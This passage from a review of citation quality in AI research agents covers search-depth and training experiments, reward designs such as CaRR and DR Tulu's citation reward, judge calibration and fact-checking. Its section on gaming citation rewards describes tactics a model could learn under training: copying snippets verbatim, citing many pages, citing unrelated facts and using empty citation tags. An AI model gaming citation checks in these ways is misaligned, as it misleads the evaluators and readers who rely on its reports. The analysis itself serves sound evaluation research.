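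## Experiments on search, writing and training

Researchers can use logs to find where citation errors begin, but they need experiments to learn whether a change to the agent would prevent them. Several teams have changed one thing, such as how much the agent searches, what the writing model receives or how developers train the model, and then scored the citations again.

An evaluator can separate missing citations from unsupported ones with two scores from *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how research agents revise their reports. The first is the share of linked claims that their sources support, and the second is the share of all claims that their sources support. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of claims that have a link. For example, if sources support 60 percent of the linked claims and 30 percent of all claims, half of the claims have a link. Most of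 the experiments below don't report both scores, so we often have to estimate which failure they changed.

### Searching more

Onweller and colleagues changed the maximum number of tool calls for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 while keeping the agent the same. The table shows the percentage of claims that the cited pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
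| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

As the agents searched more, support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude, an average of 42 points. The paper calls this a drop of about 42 percent, but relative to their starting points, GPT-5.4 lost 79 percent of its support and Claude lost 28 percent. At every search depth, at least 92 percent of links worked and at least 92 percent of pages were on topic. More searching therefore made unsupported citations more common without making them easier to notice. The test doesn't show what happened to attribution, because the paper doesn't report how many claims had no citation.

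Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has gathered many passages is more likely to mix up facts or credit them to the wrong page. This is plausible, but the decline is less steady than we might expect if each extra page added to the confusion. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 between 10 and 100, and another 21 by 150. The largest drop also came within the first 10 calls, which is few for such a model, since the proprietary models in the team's main test made at least 73.

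Small samples may explain some of the unevenness. The paper doesn't give the number of citations at each depth, but the percentages imply a minimum. GPT-5.4's score at two calls could come from as few as 14 citations (11 of them supported), and Claude's from as few as five. Claude's scores at 10 calls fit a sample of 39. If the samples were this small, Claude's decline from 74 percent at 10 calls to 58 percent at 150 could be due to chance. GPT-5.4's decline over the same range is harder to attribute to chance, because its scores require at least 98 citations at 10 calls and 120 at 150.

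The claims probably changed too. An agent that has made two calls can report little more than the main point of a page or two, while one that has made 150 has many specific figures and comparisons to include, which are harder to cite correctly. The score could therefore fall even if the model cites the same kind of claim as accurately as before.

The scoring method may also penalize reports that draw on more research:

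- The judge checks each citation separately, so a sentence that compares figures from two pages can fail against both.
- Because of backward attribution, any analysis of its own that the agent adds before a citation counts as unsupported.
- The topic check cuts pages off at 5,000 characters. The paper doesn't say whether the factual check does the same. If it does, claims taken from further down a page would fail even when the page supports them.

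To isolate the effect of overload, researchers could give a model the same useful pages each time, add different numbers of irrelevant ones, and ask it to write about the same facts. Until someone does this, overload remains one likely cause among several, and the 42 points don't measure its effect. Even so, the result means developers can't assume that a higher search limit will produce better citations.

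### Reading more of each source

An agent can also read more of each source instead of finding more sources. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop. The agent wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions, each taken from a recent paper on machine learning or language technology. The relevant sources for each question were the works cited in the paper it came from.

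In half of the runs, the agent cited papers it had retrieved from a fixed collection of 1,062 documents. In the other half, it received the relevant papers directly. The model had access to the first 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters of each paper while writing. A separate model then checked whether each cited paper supported the claim it was cited for.

| Sources | Characters shown per source | Cited claims supported | Sentences without a citation |
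|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved by the agent | 400 | 44.6% | 51.2% |
| Retrieved by the agent | 800 | 55.4% | 52.9% |
| Retrieved by the agent | 1,200 | 57.2% | 57.6% |
| Retrieved by the agent | 1,500 | 58.1% | 53.8% |
| Relevant papers supplied | 400 | 36.7% | 63.5% |
| Relevant papers supplied | 800 | 51.3% | 57.9% |
| Relevant papers supplied | 1,200 | 52.4% | 57.8% |
| Relevant papers supplied | 1,500 | 58.0% | 57.8% |

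Longer excerpts increased support by 13.5 points when the agent retrieved its own sources and by 21.3 points when it was given the relevant ones. Both gains are far larger than expected by chance. The share of sentences without a citation didn't fall with retrieved sources and fell by only about six points with supplied ones. Some of these sentences may not have needed a citation, but the results suggest that longer excerpts mainly affect support.

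Supplying the agent with the right papers made no difference to support at 1,500 characters, but it raised the share of relevant papers cited in the agent's briefs from 40 to 60 percent. Better retrieval therefore doesn't solve the problem of unsupported citations, because an agent can cite the best source on a topic and still misreport it.

Showing Chaganti's agent more of each source helped, while letting GPT-5.4 and Claude gather more sources in the search-depth test hurt. Both results would make sense if models cite badly from pages they have only partly read, because an agent that runs many searches may have seen only snippets of many pages. Neither experiment tests this explanation. The benefit of longer excerpts also conflicts with WebCiteS, an earlier study cited by Chaganti, in which giving models full pages instead of selected snippets made their citations worse.

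The first 400 characters of a paper contain its title and the start of its abstract. The model may have done better because it could read the whole abstract, rather than because longer excerpts help in general. Most of the improvement came between 400 and 800 characters, which fits this explanation. Nobody compared the judge with human readers on these briefs. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 75 percent of claims, but its ratings showed a similar rise for retrieved sources, from 44 to 61 percent.

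Chaganti also tested three ways of repairing a finished brief: deleting unsupported claims, rewriting them, and giving them new citations. These runs used shorter briefs and short excerpts. All three methods raised support from 44 percent to between 66 and 69 percent, but the share of relevant papers cited fell from 39 percent to between 27 and 30 percent. The briefs therefore became more reliable partly because they used less of the literature.

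The paper concludes that repair gives no overall benefit because the product of the two shares rose only slightly, from 0.168 to between 0.184 and 0.197. A reader who cares more about checking a brief's claims than about its coverage could reasonably prefer the repaired version. The results don't show how repair affected attribution, because the paper doesn't report the share of uncited sentences for these runs.

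### Changing what the writing model receives

Hirsch and colleagues used their analysis of AI-Q's logs to design two fixes. Both changed what the orchestrator received and left the models alone.

For the first fix, they replaced the sub-agents' notes with snippets from the pages the notes cited. The snippets were much more reliable than the notes, with errors in only 3.8 percent of those sampled. For the second, they kept the notes and added one line to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." They tested each fix separately on the 50 English questions from DeepResearch Bench. The table gives the average scores out of 100 and their standard errors.

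| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction to use only cited information | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Both fixes increased recall by about five points, which the paper calls a substantial improvement, but the standard errors are too large to be confident of that. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference between the original and the snippet version is √(3.9² + 4.1²), or about 5.7 points, which is larger than the 5.2-point gain. For the added instruction, the gain of 5.1 points is about one standard error, and researchers usually look for a difference of about two.

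All three versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could give a more precise result, but the paper doesn't report one. The strongest evidence is the 6.5-point rise in precision with snippets, which is about 1.8 standard errors. The fixes probably help, since each targets a known source of errors and all four changes are improvements, but a larger test could show a much smaller effect.

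Dividing recall by precision gives a rough estimate of the share of claims with a citation. It is about 74 percent for both the original and the version with snippets, and 76 percent with the added instruction. The snippets therefore seem to have improved support, and the instruction may have slightly improved both support and attribution. These differences are well within the margin of error.

Hirsch and colleagues also traced the errors that remained after they added the instruction. As they had expected, citation errors fell from 70 to 60 percent of the orchestrator's mistakes. The sub-agents' share of all errors in the finished reports rose from 14.8 to 23.0 percent, but the sub-agents didn't necessarily get worse. The method checks the orchestrator first, so fixing the orchestrator's mistakes can expose sub-agent mistakes that were already there.

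### Why correct answers don't teach a model to cite

The fixes described so far don't change the model's training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Many developers of open research agents reward only a correct short answer.

In the training method GRPO, the model learns from how each attempt compares with the others on the same question:

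advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the question is which town first abolished bus fares, and four of eight attempts correctly answer "Veldmark". Two of the four cite the transport office, and the other two answer from memory without a source. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, and all four correct attempts have an advantage of +1. Training therefore reinforces the uncited answers as strongly as the cited ones. If long attempts also risk exceeding a length limit, training slightly favors leaving citations out.

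*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such training. The researchers first trained a 30-billion-parameter model on worked examples that included citations. They then trained one copy further with rewards for correct answers only, and another with an additional reward for cited evidence. The test questions came from BrowseComp, and each combined about ten facts. The table shows averages per question.

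| Training | Pages cited | Facts for which the answer named everything involved | Of these, facts supported by the cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Then rewards for correct answers | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Then rewards for answers and evidence | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 |

When rewarded only for correct answers, the model cited slightly fewer pages, and the share of its stated facts that those pages supported fell from 78 to 71 percent. With the additional reward, the share rose to 80 percent. The changes are small, and the paper doesn't give the number of questions or the margin of error.

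The results suggest that rewarding a model for its answers weakens citation gradually but does not eliminate it, at least if the model has already learned to cite from examples. A model without such examples would not have learned to cite in the first place, which may partly explain why the audits found that several open agents trained on short answers cite nothing.

### Rewarding a chain of evidence

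The additional reward in this experiment is called a citation-aware rubric reward, or CaRR. It uses the structure of the training questions, which developers build by linking several facts. An invented example is "Which mayor abolished bus fares in the town whose theater was designed by an architect born in Lund?" If only correct answers were rewarded, a model could guess the mayor from the first clue, ignore the other two, and still get the full reward.

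CaRR begins by having a language model split the question into separate statements. In the example, the mayor abolished fares in the town, the architect designed the town's theater, and the architect was born in Lund. A statement counts only if it passes three checks:

1. The answer names every person, place or thing that the statement leaves unnamed.
2. The pages cited in the answer support the completed statement.
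3. The statement connects to the final answer, either directly or through other supported statements.

The share of statements that pass becomes the evidence score. To get the final reward, Zhang, Lv and colleagues divide this score by the best one among the attempts at the same question, and combine it with the reward for the answer:

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × relative evidence score

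Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If the best attempt supports all three statements, an attempt that names the right mayor but supports only one statement scores 0.7 + 0.3 × ⅓, or 0.8. The best attempt scores 1 if it also names the right mayor. An attempt that names the wrong mayor scores 0, however well it cites its sources.

CaRR rewards models for citing and for choosing pages that contain the evidence. But it doesn't check whether each citation is in the right place, because the judge compares every statement with the combined text of all the cited pages. A model could swap the citations for the sentences about the theater and the fares and still get full marks. CaRR therefore doesn't directly penalize the misattribution that often appeared in the logs of Salesforce's agent.

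The method also needs questions with a known answer and a fixed set of facts. The team tested the trained model on the open-ended questions in DeepResearch Bench, where its reports scored 42.0 for quality, compared with 39.3 for the model trained only on correct answers. But they didn't score the citations in these reports.

### DR Tulu's citation reward

Shao and colleagues trained their open agent, DR Tulu, on long reports instead of short answers. They began with Qwen3-8B and trained it on about 16,000 examples of research, with questions that called for both long and short answers. They then used reinforcement learning, with a main reward for the content of the reports and smaller ones for citations, searching and format. The citation reward is

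citation reward = 0.6 × *F* + 0.4 × *V*

*V* measures whether citations are valid, as the share of distinct cited IDs that match a retrieved snippet. An invented ID lowers *V*, and a report without citations scores zero.

*F* measures whether claims have the citations they need. A language model extracts the claims, and a judge gives each one two scores. The first, *r*, is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. The second, *p*, is 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. For a claim without a citation, *p* is always 1, and *r* is 1 if the claim needs no citation and 0 if it does. Each claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two:

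*f* = 2 × *r* × *p* ÷ (*r* + *p*)

If both scores are 0, *f* is 0 as well. *F* is the average of *f* over all claims. Consider a report with five claims about Veldmark:

| Claim | *r* | *p* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a snippet that fully supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites a snippet that partly supports it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cites a relevant snippet that doesn't support it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs a citation but has none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
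| Needs no citation and has none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*F* is 2.67 ÷ 5, or 0.53. All three cited IDs exist, so *V* is 1 and the reward is 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4, or 0.72. If the agent had invented the ID for the third claim, *V* would be two thirds and the reward would fall to 0.59. The reward is therefore lower for a fabricated citation than for an unsupported citation to a real source.

The reward doesn't distinguish between unsupported and missing citations, since both give a claim an *f* of 0. Reports A and B from the section on measurement, one with 38 uncited claims and the other with 38 unsupported citations, would both get a reward of 0.43, because each has an *F* of 0.05 and a *V* of 1.

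The first supported citation also raises the reward much more than later ones do. If every claim in a 40-claim report needs a citation, a report with none gets a reward of 0. Adding one supported citation raises the reward to 0.415, because *V* rises from 0 to 1, and each further supported citation adds only 0.015. The separate format reward increases the initial gain by giving points for including at least one citation. Training therefore discourages reports with no citations much more strongly than it encourages good citations for every claim.

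### What the training changed

Shao and colleagues scored the model's citations on ScholarQA-CS2 at each stage. The last column is recall divided by precision, a rough estimate of claim attribution.

| Stage | Citation precision | Citation recall | Recall ÷ precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's tools and prompt | 53.7 | 40.3 | 75% |
| After training on examples | 65.3 | 51.6 | 79% |
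| After reinforcement learning | 90.5 | 71.6 | 79% |

Precision rose by 37 points over the two stages of training, while the estimate of attribution rose by only four. The tools and the prompt had already led the model to cite sources for most of its claims, and training mainly taught it to choose sources that supported those claims. The benchmark's stricter rule for recall makes the attribution estimate too low, and the size of the error may differ between stages.

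DR Tulu's final scores show that a small open-weight model can cite well. Its precision and recall in this test were higher than those of OpenAI's research agent. But the model was trained with a citation reward that closely resembles the benchmark's measures. Citation support also improved after training in a separate test with 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. The judge in that test was lenient, because its instructions allowed it to accept a source if only its title was available and the title looked relevant.

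It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues tested removing it only after 650 training steps, when they made two copies of the model and trained both for another 650, one with the reward and one without. On ScholarQA-CS2, the copy with the reward scored 86.4 and the copy without it scored 86.7. Half of this score depends on citations, so the citations can't have become much worse without the reward unless the content improved to compensate.

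The main training run lasted much longer and gave a different result. The team turned the citation reward off after 650 steps because it was no longer improving the results and made training much slower. They turned it back on at step 3,350 because the citations had become worse, and kept it on until training ended at step 4,000. Perhaps a model continues to cite well for several hundred steps without the reward and then gets worse, which the short comparison would have missed. But the long run had no control group, so something else may have caused the decline.

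Training doesn't seem to require a powerful judge. When the team used Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from, to write the grading criteria and judge the reports, the agent scored 85.3 on the benchmark after 1,000 steps. With OpenAI models in these roles, it scored 85.8.

### How models can game citation rewards

Training reinforces whatever raises a model's score, including behavior its developers didn't intend. The simplest way to get a high score for support is to copy a sentence word for word from a snippet and cite that snippet. The citation is good and almost certain to pass, but the report becomes a collection of excerpts that may not answer the question.

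To discourage copying, DR Tulu uses grading criteria that change during training. At each step, a language model compares the agent's attempts at a question and writes new criteria that separate good attempts from bad ones. Some penalize behavior such as verbatim copying. The program keeps up to five criteria per question, choosing those on which the attempts differ most.

If every attempt copies to the same extent, the program discards a criterion against copying, because all the attempts get the same score on it. The method therefore works best while the model still uses its own words in some attempts. Shao and colleagues report that unwanted behavior dropped in a small test where the model kept answering with computer code, but they give no figures for copying.

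A model can also improve its chance of citing a page that supports the claim by citing as many pages as possible. CaRR limits this by reading at most 20 cited addresses per answer. DR Tulu's reward has no such limit, and its judge evaluates all the snippets cited for a claim together, so irrelevant extra snippets may not lower the reward. The trained agent doesn't seem to have exploited this. It averaged 36 citations in answers of about 1,900 words, while Ai2 ScholarQA averaged 61 in answers of about 2,100.

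A model can also collect easy points by citing facts unrelated to the answer. In the Veldmark example, it could name any architect born in Lund and cite a page that confirms the birthplace. CaRR's third check prevents this by requiring the architect to connect to the town and the mayor. When Zhang, Lv and colleagues removed the check while training a smaller model, its accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5 to 15.1 percent. When they gave evidence points to attempts with wrong answers as well as right ones, accuracy fell to 13.3 percent, partly because training reinforced some of the wrong answers. The safeguards therefore help a model find answers, but these figures do not measure how much they improve its citations.

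Giving evidence too much weight in the reward can also lower accuracy. The smaller model did best when evidence made up 30 percent of the reward. At 50 percent, its accuracy on GAIA fell from 50.2 to 42.4 percent. The paper suggests that the higher weight shifted training away from finding the right answer.

Stricter rules about what counts as a citation prevent some of the easier ways to game citation checks. The prompt in *Dr.Credit* (2026), another method for training research agents, allows citations only to pages that the agent has successfully opened. It forbids citing invented IDs, failed page visits or IDs from search results, and it forbids putting citation tags around empty text or punctuation. An empty tag could otherwise satisfy a program that only checks whether a report contains a citation. Ordinary code can enforce most of these rules.

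Even without such tricks, a model may learn to score well with the judge used in training rather than to cite well. Zhang, Lv and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers on 164 statements and found that it was right about whether the cited sources supported them 95 percent of the time. But they checked the judge on answers from before reinforcement learning, when the model had not yet had a chance to learn the judge's weaknesses.

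### Which failure is easier to fix

A near-total lack of citations seems easier to fix than unsupported citations. With only DR Tulu's tools and prompt, Qwen3-8B went from citing nothing to citing sources for roughly three quarters of its claims. Raising its citation precision from 54 to 91 percent took thousands of worked examples and about 27,000 GPU hours. Missing citations are also easier to detect, because finding them doesn't require reading the sources.

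This advantage applies mainly to agents that cite almost nothing. The remaining gaps are harder to close. AI-Q's orchestrator already cited most of its claims, but its most common error was still a missing citation. Even with the instruction to use only cited information, three in ten claims lacked full support from a citation. Chaganti's agent was instructed to cite sources in each sentence, yet it left more than half of its sentences uncited, regardless of how much source text it received.

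The evidence also has an important gap, because none of these experiments added source IDs and a citation requirement to Smolagents or Tongyi, which cited almost nothing. Such a test would require few resources. It would need to score both whether claims have citations and whether the cited sources support them, because an agent required to cite every claim may attach the nearest available page, replacing a missing citation with an unsupported one.

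## How far the scores can be trusted

Almost every support score in the previous sections depends on a language model judging whether a page backs a claim. When Ben Avraham and colleagues tried other judges, the agents' ranking on citations held but the scores changed. Judges can agree and still be wrong, so researchers need citations whose correct labels they already know to test the judges' accuracy.

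### How accurate LLM judges are

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (July 2026), Leung, Lumer and colleagues tested eight judges on a single long report covering 25 topics. The team had put errors into about 60 percent of the report's claims. One altered claim describes the Taylor series as a finite sum and cites an online calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one, so the page is relevant but doesn't support the claim.

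The report contained 624 pairs of a claim and a cited page. Each judge made 1,248 decisions, two for each pair: whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. To establish the correct answers, six models voted on every decision and a person reviewed the votes, including those on 378 decisions where the models disagreed. By these answers, 79.3 percent of the pages were relevant, but only 18.4 percent supported their claims.

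In the table, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of citations accepted by a judge that were good) and recall (the share of good citations that the judge accepted).

| Judge | Cost relative to the cheapest | Relevance F1 | Support F1 | Support kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 | 0.701 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
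| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 | 0.590 |

More expensive judges aren't reliably more accurate. On support, the margins of error of all eight judges overlap, so their order in the table could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini came first on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 on support, but both were among the six models that voted on the correct answers, which may have helped them. Leung and colleagues argue that using some of the same models as voters and judges doesn't explain their findings about cost and quality.

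### Why one F1 score hides the bias

A judge can make two kinds of error: accepting a bad citation or rejecting a good one. F1 adds them together:

F1 = 2 × good accepted ÷ (2 × good accepted + bad accepted + good rejected)

A lenient judge and a strict one can get the same F1 score. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18.3 percent of the good citations and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47.0 percent, yet their F1 scores are almost equal.

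| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Good citations accepted | 94 of 115 | 61 of 115 |
| Bad citations accepted | 71 of 509 | 12 of 509 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Support score for the report (correct answer: 18%) | 26% | 12% |

The same report gets more than twice the score from one judge as from the other. The size and direction of the error also depend on how well the report cites. If *p* is the true share of supported claims, *m* the share of good citations that the judge rejects and *a* the share of bad ones that it accepts, then

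measured support = *p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × *a*

If the two judges made errors at the same rates on other reports, an agent whose sources support 80 percent of its claims would score 68 percent with GPT-5.4-mini and 43 percent with GPT-OSS-120B. An agent whose sources support 10 percent of its claims would score 21 and 7 percent. Both judges would rank the agents correctly but understate the gap between them. This is a reason to trust a single judge's rankings more than its percentages, at least when the agents are far apart.

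Across all eight judges, the main error on support was rejecting good citations. The judges caught about 86 percent of even the subtlest planted errors and nearly all of the cruder ones, such as negations. On relevance, every judge was too strict, accepting between 42.9 and 72.0 percent of pages when they should have accepted 79.3 percent. This is partly because they were also prompted to check whether the page provides supporting information, so some judges failed pages that were on topic but contradicted the claim.

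These results suggest that, for agents that cite well, the audits are more likely to understate than overstate how well the citations support the claims. The calibration study reused the pipeline of Onweller and colleagues, who reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions by hand but don't report how often the judge was wrong or in which direction.

The reference answers in the calibration study may be too strict. The team altered about 60 percent of the claims, but 82 percent of the pairs are labeled unsupported, which means many unaltered claims must also have been labeled unsupported. Either the original report had many bad citations, or the voting models and the reviewer were too strict. If they were too strict, the judges reject even more good citations than the study found. The study also used only one report and one set of prompts, and planted errors may be easier to catch than the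 ones agents make.

### Judges that drift

A judge's strictness can change during a test. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), a judge searched the web to decide whether 31,980 references written by language models were real. It called 37 percent of the first 16,500 fabricated and 49 percent of the next 7,500, although the mix of references was nearly the same. It also skipped its checks more often, with no recorded effort for 13 percent of references, up from under 2 percent. Its effort later recovered, but the share it called fabricated stayed at about 50 percent.

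An evaluator who tested one agent early in such a run and another later could mistake the judge's drift for a difference between the agents. The risk is probably smaller for support checks, where the program gives the judge a fixed page instead of having it search for evidence.

Naboulsi also shows how a validation can make a judge look more accurate than it is. In a first check of 50 references, the judge's labels matched a person's on 96 percent. But 88 percent of the references were real, so labeling all of them real would have scored 88 percent. In a second check of 150 references with more fabrications, the judge's weighted accuracy was 72 percent, compared with 55 percent for labeling everything real. About a fifth of the references it labeled fabricated were real. The same person labeled both samples, so the checks don't show how often a second reader would have disagreed.

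### Human labels can be wrong too

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, as Hirsch and colleagues did with 50 sentences from AI-Q's reports. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably people can do the harder task of deciding whether a claim in a research report agrees with the scientific literature.

The researchers recruited PhD students who had published in their fields to write research questions on their specialties. Three research agents, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, answered the questions. Each student picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. A quarter of the claims they labeled were hidden test items with known answers, and their full pay depended on how they labeled these. The researchers made most of the test items by inserting a mistake into a real sentence, for example by reversing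 cause and effect or extending a finding too far.

Working alone, the specialists correctly labeled only 87 of the 143 test items (60.8 percent). Since 120 items contained a planted mistake, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84 percent. Even if the specialists wrongly rejected all 23 sound claims, they must have missed at least 33 of the 120 mistakes.

The 60.8 percent accuracy was measured on a test set with planted mistakes, so it isn't an estimate of how accurate people would be on an ordinary report. Without those mistakes, 27 percent of the claims in the set were unsupported, and people who tend to overlook errors will be more accurate when there are fewer of them.

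Huang and colleagues propose a remedy called Audit-then-Score, in which labels stay open to challenge:

1. A verification agent checks the claims and gives a verdict with evidence for each.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, an auditor compares the agent's evidence with the reasons for the label.
3. If the agent's case is stronger, the auditor changes the label.
4. The program then scores the agent against the revised labels.

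The specialists audited the labels in three rounds, with a stronger agent each time, and the labels' accuracy on the test items rose to 80.4, then 85.3, then 90.9 percent. In the first audit, the specialists adopted the agent's correct answer for 32 items, rejected its wrong answer for 19 and accepted its wrong answer for only 4, so they weren't simply deferring to it. The revised labels were more accurate than those of the specialists alone (61 percent) or the agent alone (73 percent). The three audits together took about half as much of the specialists' time as the original labeling.

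The method can't correct mistakes that the specialist and the agent share, because an audit begins only when they disagree. Both were wrong about 16 items in the first round, and those labels stayed wrong. Repeated revisions could also make the labels reflect the habits of the agents that propose the changes. To limit this, the team plans a new expert audit whenever more than 5 percent of the verdicts have changed.

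When a judge disagrees with a human label, the label may therefore be wrong. Huang and colleagues reexamined such disagreements on an older benchmark, SciFact, and raised their verifier's estimated accuracy from 84.6 to 94.7 percent. But this procedure can hardly lower a score, because it doesn't recheck the cases where the verifier and the label agree, and both may be wrong.

Human labels of citation support are probably much more accurate than the specialists' 61 percent, because checking support means reading one page, whereas checking a claim against the literature can take hours. The support labels still need the same scrutiny, including a check by a second reader.

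### Errors from fetching pages

A judge can only assess the text that the evaluator's program gives it, which may differ from what the agent read. The table shows how each problem affects the two measures.

| Problem | Claim attribution | Measured support |
|---|---|---|
| A paywall or a block on automated visitors | No effect | Too low if the program counts it as a failure; otherwise the score covers only the readable pages |
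| The page has gone offline since the agent read it | No effect | The same |
| The page has changed since the agent read it | No effect | Usually too low |
| A cookie notice loads instead of the article | No effect | Too low, because the notice supports nothing |
| The program cuts off or summarizes the page | No effect | Usually too low; too high if the missing part contradicts the claim |
| The agent invented the address | Too high, because it counts as a citation | Too high if the program leaves out pages that don't load |

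In one experiment by Rao and colleagues, websites refused between 6.6 and 17.0 percent of the requests for cited pages, depending on the model. Most of these sites belonged to academic publishers. When the team opened such pages in a real browser, 99.7 percent existed.

How one website is counted can change a model's score considerably. Reddit, which restricts automated checks, supplied 18.2 percent of GPT-5.1's citations. Counting Reddit's pages as dead instead of live raises the share of GPT-5.1's links that didn't work from 8.5 percent to 26.7 percent.

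Site blocks also affect some subjects more than others. When Naboulsi had a judge recheck 6,852 references, it couldn't verify 3.6 percent of the medical ones and 2.2 percent of those from other academic fields. For about a quarter of all the references it couldn't verify, the judge reported that a site had refused access. An agent that cites medical journals could therefore score worse than one that cites blogs, even if both cite equally well.

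*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses an archive check like that of Rao and colleagues, but only for pages that a site reports as missing. It treats a link with no saved copy as likely rather than definitely invented.

Even when a page loads, shortening it may introduce errors. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* has a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, summarize each page before the judge sees it. If the summary leaves out the figure that an agent cited, a good citation fails. A program can also scramble tables and formulas in PDFs, so *CompareDR* bars its judge from relying on unverified tables or formulas alone to confirm exact calculations.

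It is unclear whether Onweller and colleagues also applied the 5,000-character limit of their relevance check to the support check. Their pseudocode passes the same page text to both checks. Both prompts that Leung and colleagues publish for the pipeline have a field for the page's content, but neither gives a limit. Even if the limit did apply, it couldn't explain most of the differences between models unless some models cited much longer pages, or later parts of pages, than others.

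A program can count citations without opening the links, so none of the problems in the table can make attribution scores too low. Paywalls and dead links therefore can't explain why Smolagents and Tongyi had almost no attributed claims.

### False claims with matching sources

Even a perfect judge with perfect copies of every page would measure only whether sources support claims, not whether the claims are true. Ben Avraham and colleagues demonstrated this with 15 pairs of claims. Each pair had a true claim and a false claim on the same topic, each with a source that supports it. In one pair, the true claim is that illicit activity accounts for less than 1 percent of cryptocurrency transactions. The false claim is that about 46 percent of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity, and it cites a 2019 study that reports this figure.

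The team started with the 15 true claims, gradually replaced them with their false counterparts, and scored each set in two ways. Citation accuracy under FACT, the method from DeepResearch Bench, stayed near 100 percent even when every claim was false. The factuality score in *DREAM*, which searches the web for evidence for and against each claim, fell almost in proportion to the number of false claims.

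The researchers built the pairs to produce this result by choosing sources that would pass a citation check, and FACT correctly judged that the sources matched the claims. The test shows that citation accuracy can't detect a false claim with a matching source, but it doesn't measure how often research agents make such claims.

The test was also fairly easy for the fact-checker. Many of the false claims are well-known myths, such as that people use only 10 percent of their brains, and a web search quickly finds corrections. A few are less clear-cut, including the claim that widespread adoption of electric cars "may increase emissions" because of mining and refining for batteries. To rate it false, the evaluator has to interpret a hedged statement and weigh competing evidence.

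### Support or truth as the target

One position is that support is the right test of a citation because others can repeat it. Two people who disagree can check the same sentence on the same page without first settling a scientific dispute. Like this test, Rashkin and colleagues' definition of attribution does not consider whether a claim is true.

Independent fact-checking is also harder and more expensive. On the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, four older fact-checkers that rely mainly on search snippets chose correctly between "supported" and "unsupported" for 52.5 to 58.5 percent of claims. The team's own verifier reached 83.4 percent with GPT-4.1, at $1.16 per claim. Han and colleagues' support check cost at most $3.46 per thousand claims, less than a three-hundredth as much per claim. A fact-checker also depends on what its search engine finds, and Ben Avraham and colleagues acknowledge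 that this can bias their scores. Their factuality formula leaves out claims that the program can't verify, so a high score may reflect only the claims that were easy to check.

Ben Avraham et al. and Huang et al. argue instead that checking whether a cited source supports a claim isn't enough. The source may be outdated, disputed or chosen because it fits the claim, as with the bitcoin study. Such a check also ignores uncited claims, which make up nearly all the content of some open-source agents' reports.

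Checking whether sources support the claims that cite them is the better way to find bad citations, since a true claim can still cite the wrong source. But it can't establish that a report is accurate, so an evaluator also needs to fact-check the claims, as in *CompareDR*. If fact-checking every claim is impractical, an evaluator could check the support for every citation and fact-check a sample of claims. The sample should include uncited claims, because an agent like Tongyi often cites nothing, and then only a fact-check can show whether its claims are accurate.

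## What each failure costs the reader

Unlike an evaluator's program, which opens every citation in a report, most readers open few or none. The harm from a missing or unsupported citation therefore depends on how readers react to it. Researchers have studied these reactions mainly with short answers from chatbots and AI search engines, so the results may not fully apply to long reports.

### Whether citations raise trust

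*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 303 people. Each person asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links that a search engine had found for the answer, while others saw random links taken from earlier participants' questions.

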